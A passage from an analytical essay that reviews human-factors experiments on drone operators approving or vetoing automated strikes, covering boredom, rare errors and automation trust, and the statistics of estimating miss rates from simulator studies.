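None of these experiments compared a default of firing with a default of holding fire. In the Australian experiment, doing nothing always meant no shot. In the Belgian experiment with time limits, the next trial began if a participant didn't answer. Cadets in the earlier Belgian experiment took an average of 4.6 seconds per dilemma, so a 4-second limit could have cut off many decisions, all of which would have become strikes under timed veto.

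*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) proposes three ways of dividing morally loaded tasks between people and software, with different degrees of autonomy for the software. Varying the software's autonomy is a broader change than switching the default for a single strike.

The default could affect judgment even when the operator has plenty of time. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An operator with doubts about a target might therefore refuse to approve a strike under consent but let the same strike proceed under timed veto. The Australian clips could test this if the gun fired at the end of each clip unless the cadet stopped it. If cadets who had watched the whole clip then let the gun shoot more unarmed people than they shot under the original rule, the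 default would have changed their decisions as well as the outcomes when they missed a decision.

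## How far simulator error rates apply to real strikes

The 13% miss rate for MAUVE's timed veto comes from volunteers who had about two hours of training and worked half-hour sessions in which cancellations came up regularly and nobody could be hurt. Some differences from real operations would probably raise the miss rate and others lower it, so no simple factor converts a simulator's error rate into one for real strikes.

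### Long, quiet sessions

Most experiments with a veto lasted half an hour or less. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, operators of the Predator, an armed US Air Force drone, work shifts of up to 12 hours and may spend much of that time watching one house. Lawrence Spinetta, a former Predator squadron commander, told MIT News that attention to detail "can go out the window when boredom sets in".

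*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on boredom in four-hour sessions. Hart's master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty participants with usable data each supervised four unmanned vehicles that did most of the searching and tracking themselves. Only four targets appeared in each session, at most two of them hostile, and the mission required less than 2% of a participant's time. Participants sat three to a room, with food, magazines and a second screen for the internet.

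Hart measured attention from video recordings. On average, participants concentrated on the simulator 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else 22% of the time, and ignored it for the other 44%. Concentration fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. Yet Cummings and colleagues report that participants generally responded faster to the system's prompts as the session went on.

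The armed vehicle needed the participant's approval to fire, so inattention could prevent strikes but not cause them. Five participants destroyed neither hostile target, and a little over a third destroyed both. If the rest destroyed one each, the group missed about 40% of its possible strikes, although the vehicles may never have found some of those targets. Hart's measures don't include wrongful strikes.

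Distraction did not always hurt performance. Cummings and colleagues report that four of the five top performers were distracted more than a third of the time. The second-best performer debated politics with another participant for two hours, but Hart counted that he turned back to the simulator about 42 times an hour. He was distracted for 37% of the session. If that share also held during the debate and his absences were all equally long, each would have lasted about 32 seconds.

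About 2% of strike announcements would then begin and expire during one absence with a 30-second countdown, and about 20% would with a 15-second countdown. Real absences vary, so some would outlast either countdown. His strategy worked in a simulator that waited for his approval, but it would be riskier under timed veto. Alerts might bring operators back in time. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up with two four-hour sessions per person, found that alerts could help operators who were distracted for much of the session but might not suit those who could stay focused.

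Wohleber and colleagues measured decisions about weapons over a longer session. Their 131 students spent two hours in ALOA, the simulator Lin used, with about two events a minute. Each student received 60 weapon requests under consent, with 20 seconds to answer. The software's recommendations were right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

In the group with less reliable software, accuracy on the weapon task held steady for about 45 minutes and then stayed below its starting level for an hour. When accuracy was lowest, the effect size of the drop was 1.99, where 0.8 counts as large. Accuracy recovered completely in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the vehicles were nearly finished. The other group had a shorter dip in the second hour. Each 15-minute block contained only seven to nine weapon requests, so a few difficult pictures could have caused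 some of these changes if everyone saw them in the same order.

Students agreed with the software's weapon recommendations less as time passed, although the researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more. Students also left more requests unopened after the first 45 minutes. The two trends may be linked, because a student who never opens a request can't confirm the recommendation. Under timed veto, the software would have acted on those unopened requests, so a half-hour comparison could understate the difference between consent and veto in the second hour of a shift.

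Accuracy fell sooner in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), which tested 22 US soldiers who were not specifically UAV operators. They watched a map for threats and symbol changes. In a quiet two-hour session with four events a minute, they responded correctly 92% of the time in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. In a busy session with 19 events a minute, they averaged 91%. This contrast is tentative because an analysis of both sessions found no significant effect on accuracy. The soldiers had to go without caffeine for 16 hours beforehand, which may have made the decline steeper than on a real shift. But if the timing is typical, a 30-minute experiment ends just as accuracy reaches its lowest level.

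### Rare errors

In most of the experiments described so far, 10% to 50% of the software's proposals were wrong, presumably far more than a military would accept. Operators tended to catch a smaller share of the errors when the software was more reliable, and that share could fall further when errors are rare.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The software made only two errors, overlooking one target and marking one thing that was not a target. Only 34% of participants caught the overlooked target, while 67% caught the false alarm.

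The false alarm is the closer equivalent of a wrong strike announcement, and a third of the participants failed to identify it (95% confidence interval about 23% to 44%). Trust in the software rose among participants who didn't notice the errors and fell among those who did. An operator who lets a wrong strike through without realising it may therefore check the next strike less carefully.

*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which 96 people monitored several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Participants caught errors about equally often at all three reliability levels, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. The researchers conclude that people form one level of trust for a whole system. If so,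 participants' trust in the 95% display also reflected the more frequent errors of the other displays, and the experiment does not show how people monitor a system that almost never fails.

Research on visual search gives more reason to expect operators to miss rare errors. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game about security screening, and reports very poor detection of the rarest items. Search tasks usually have no time limit, whereas an operator may face a countdown. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) found that people also often miss rare hazards when they see a changing road scene only briefly.

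Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. The psychologists Fleck and Mitroff found that people searching for rare targets often knew a target was there but had already answered, too quickly, that there was none. They missed far fewer when they could correct their answers. Under consent, a short delay after approval could give an operator the same chance to correct a mistake. A timed veto already lets the operator reconsider until the countdown ends, provided they haven't moved on to something else.

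Rarity can raise the miss rate even if the operator never gets careless. Suppose the operator judges how wrong each target looks on a numerical scale. Right targets average 0 and wrong ones 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The operator considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a lost one and tries to minimise the total harm. If $w$ is the share of announcements that are wrong, the best policy is to veto any target that scores above

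$$x = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-w}{9w}.$$

| Share of announcements that are wrong | Miss rate | Wrongful strikes per 1,000 announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 16 |
| 5% | 27% | 13 |
| 1% | 58% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.9 |

In this invented example, the operator is equally good at telling right targets from wrong ones in every row. As software errors become rarer, a suspicious-looking target is more likely to be a correct one, so the operator needs stronger evidence before vetoing. Wrongful strikes therefore fall by a much smaller proportion than the software's errors. Applying the laboratory miss rate of 8% to software with 0.1% errors would predict 0.08 wrongful strikes per 1,000 announcements, while the model gives about eleven times as many.

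The result depends heavily on how bad the operator considers each kind of error. An operator who considered a wrongful strike 1,000 times as bad as losing a correct one would fail to veto only 16% of the wrong targets in the last row, but would also veto 16% of the right ones.

### Volunteers, prizes and compressed time

A laboratory can't reproduce the stakes of a real strike. Real operators would presumably give much more weight to a wrongful strike than MAUVE's scoring did, so there should be fewer wrongful strikes and more lost strikes in real operations than in the simulator.

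But prizes can also make volunteers unusually attentive. Hart's participants earned $125 and could win a $250 gift card, and she says the gift card made them try harder than she expected. Reynolds's participants said his $100 prize had a similar effect on them.

Real stakes also bring stress, and its effect is harder to predict. In Wohleber's experiment, students who reported more distress left more requests unopened. On the weapon task, they also tended to be less accurate than other students with the less reliable software, but more accurate with the more reliable software. These are only correlations, and falling behind could have caused the distress.

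None of the experiments described here gave trained UAV operators and students the same veto task. The closest comparison was between West Point cadets and the public, who differed in more than training. In Hart's experiment, six of the eight top performers had military experience, compared with 43% of all participants. If 43% means 13 of the 30 participants, at least six of them would be in the top eight by chance about 5% of the time. Hart also compared the top performers by sex and gaming experience, so one unusual split is weak evidence that military experience helped.

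Experience may not greatly increase the number of vehicles a person can handle. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with experienced operators, concludes that one operator can monitor the health and status of up to 15 aircraft but can't manage the missions and sensors of more than three. The limit of three is no higher than those from experiments with students, although comparisons between studies are often inaccurate, according to the same paper. The limit also doesn't show whether experienced operators are better at recognising a wrong target.

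The type of session can also affect who does well. Lin found that video game experience was associated with better performance and less distress in a one-hour session. In Hart's four-hour session, frequent players did worse at destroying hostile targets, which she attributes to a need for constant stimulation. The tasks differed and Hart's sample was small, but a military that chose operators with a short, busy test might select people who do badly on a long, quiet shift.

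Training time has uncertain effects too. Reynolds gave his participants five minutes of practice, and Wohleber's had about an hour. More training should prevent errors that come from confusion about the controls. But after months of work with reliable software, operators could learn that checking is rarely worth the effort, and an experiment lasting a few hours can't measure that.

MAUVE also compressed time about fourfold. At real speed, its targets would have come up once every 6.3 minutes. The faster pace probably caused some errors through overload and prevented others by keeping operators busy. If the countdown were slowed by the same factor, operators would have up to two minutes to veto a strike instead of 30 seconds, but a real system might not allow that long.

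### Why combat records are no substitute

Records of real strikes would avoid these artificial conditions, but they would be a poor basis for estimating a miss rate. An experimenter knows which targets are wrong, whereas after a real veto nobody may ever find out whether the target was valid. A wrongful strike counts as an error only if someone discovers the mistake, so the records would tend to leave out the errors that were hardest to recognise.

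Comparing consent with veto in real strikes would be even harder, because commanders might allow a veto only for targets they considered clear, or only when operators were too busy to approve each strike. A difference in errors could then come from the targets or the workload rather than the arrangement. An experimenter can assign the arrangements at random and give every group the same targets.

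Rare errors would also be very slow to accumulate. If one announcement in 1,000 were wrong, researchers would need about 300,000 announcements to collect 300 wrong ones, which would take nearly 8,000 hours at MAUVE's pace of 38 targets an hour. Planting extra errors in real operations would endanger people. Another reason for using a simulator, according to Wohleber and colleagues, is that no multi-vehicle system was yet in service to study.

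### How many wrong announcements a low miss rate requires

Even a perfect result in a simulator proves less than it may seem to. Suppose operators face $n$ wrong announcements and stop them all. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the decisions are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

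The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3. An experimenter therefore needs about 300 wrong announcements, with none missed, to show that the miss rate is below 1%. At three per session, that takes 100 sessions. If operators miss one, the experimenter needs about 470 announcements. MAUVE's three veto operators faced 15 cancelled targets, so even if they had stopped every one, the upper bound would have been 18%.

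Repeated decisions by the same person weaken the result further. Suppose 10% of operators miss one wrong strike in ten and the rest never miss any, so the average miss rate is 1%. The table gives the probability that an experiment with 300 wrong announcements finds no misses.

| Operators | Wrong announcements each | Probability of no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 30 | 37% |

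With only ten operators, the experimenter has a good chance of recruiting nobody who is prone to missing wrong strikes. Extra decisions by the same ten people do little to fix that. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent decisions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of decisions per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. In this example $\rho$ is about 0.09, so 300 decisions by ten people are worth about 82 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.7%.

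The formula assumes that a person's miss rate stays constant, but catching an error can change how carefully someone checks. Participants in the near-perfect automation experiment trusted the software less after noticing a failure. People may therefore be more likely to catch the second and third planted errors in a session than the first, whereas in the field they may go months after a first error without encountering another. Wrong targets can also resemble each other. If 100 people all judge the same three wrong targets, their miss rate may be a poor guide to how often people would miss a fourth that is harder to recognise.

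*Characterizing Human Performance*, by Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, describes a design that avoids some of these problems. Each participant searches for a target in 1,000 trials, and the last trial always contains one. The share of trials with a target ranges from one half to one in 1,000, depending on the group. In the group with the rarest targets, each person sees only one target, after 999 trials without any.

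A timed-veto experiment could copy this design, with one wrong strike after 999 right ones. At the 3.5 seconds that Reynolds's participants took per image, each session would last about an hour. Testing 300 people would be expensive but possible, at least with images that are quick to judge.

### Directions and rates

An experiment's comparisons between groups are more likely to apply in the field than its error rates. If unrealistic pictures or low stakes affect two groups equally, the difference between them can still be in the right direction. The safest comparison to apply is the default's effect on unexamined strikes, because the rules determine that effect regardless of the operator.

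Lin's finding that overloaded operators leave more requests unopened probably also applies to real strikes. Foroughi and colleagues similarly found in a 2019 experiment that people caught fewer automation errors when workload was high. But errors may also rise when operators have very little to do, since Kelley's soldiers seem to have done worse in the quiet session than in the busy one.

The absolute rates don't carry over, because each one depends on how hard the errors were to see and how often they occurred.

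The size of a difference between two simulator conditions applies to real strikes no better than the error rates do. Consent and exception performed almost equally in Reynolds, but the difference could be large on a long shift with more unanswered announcements.
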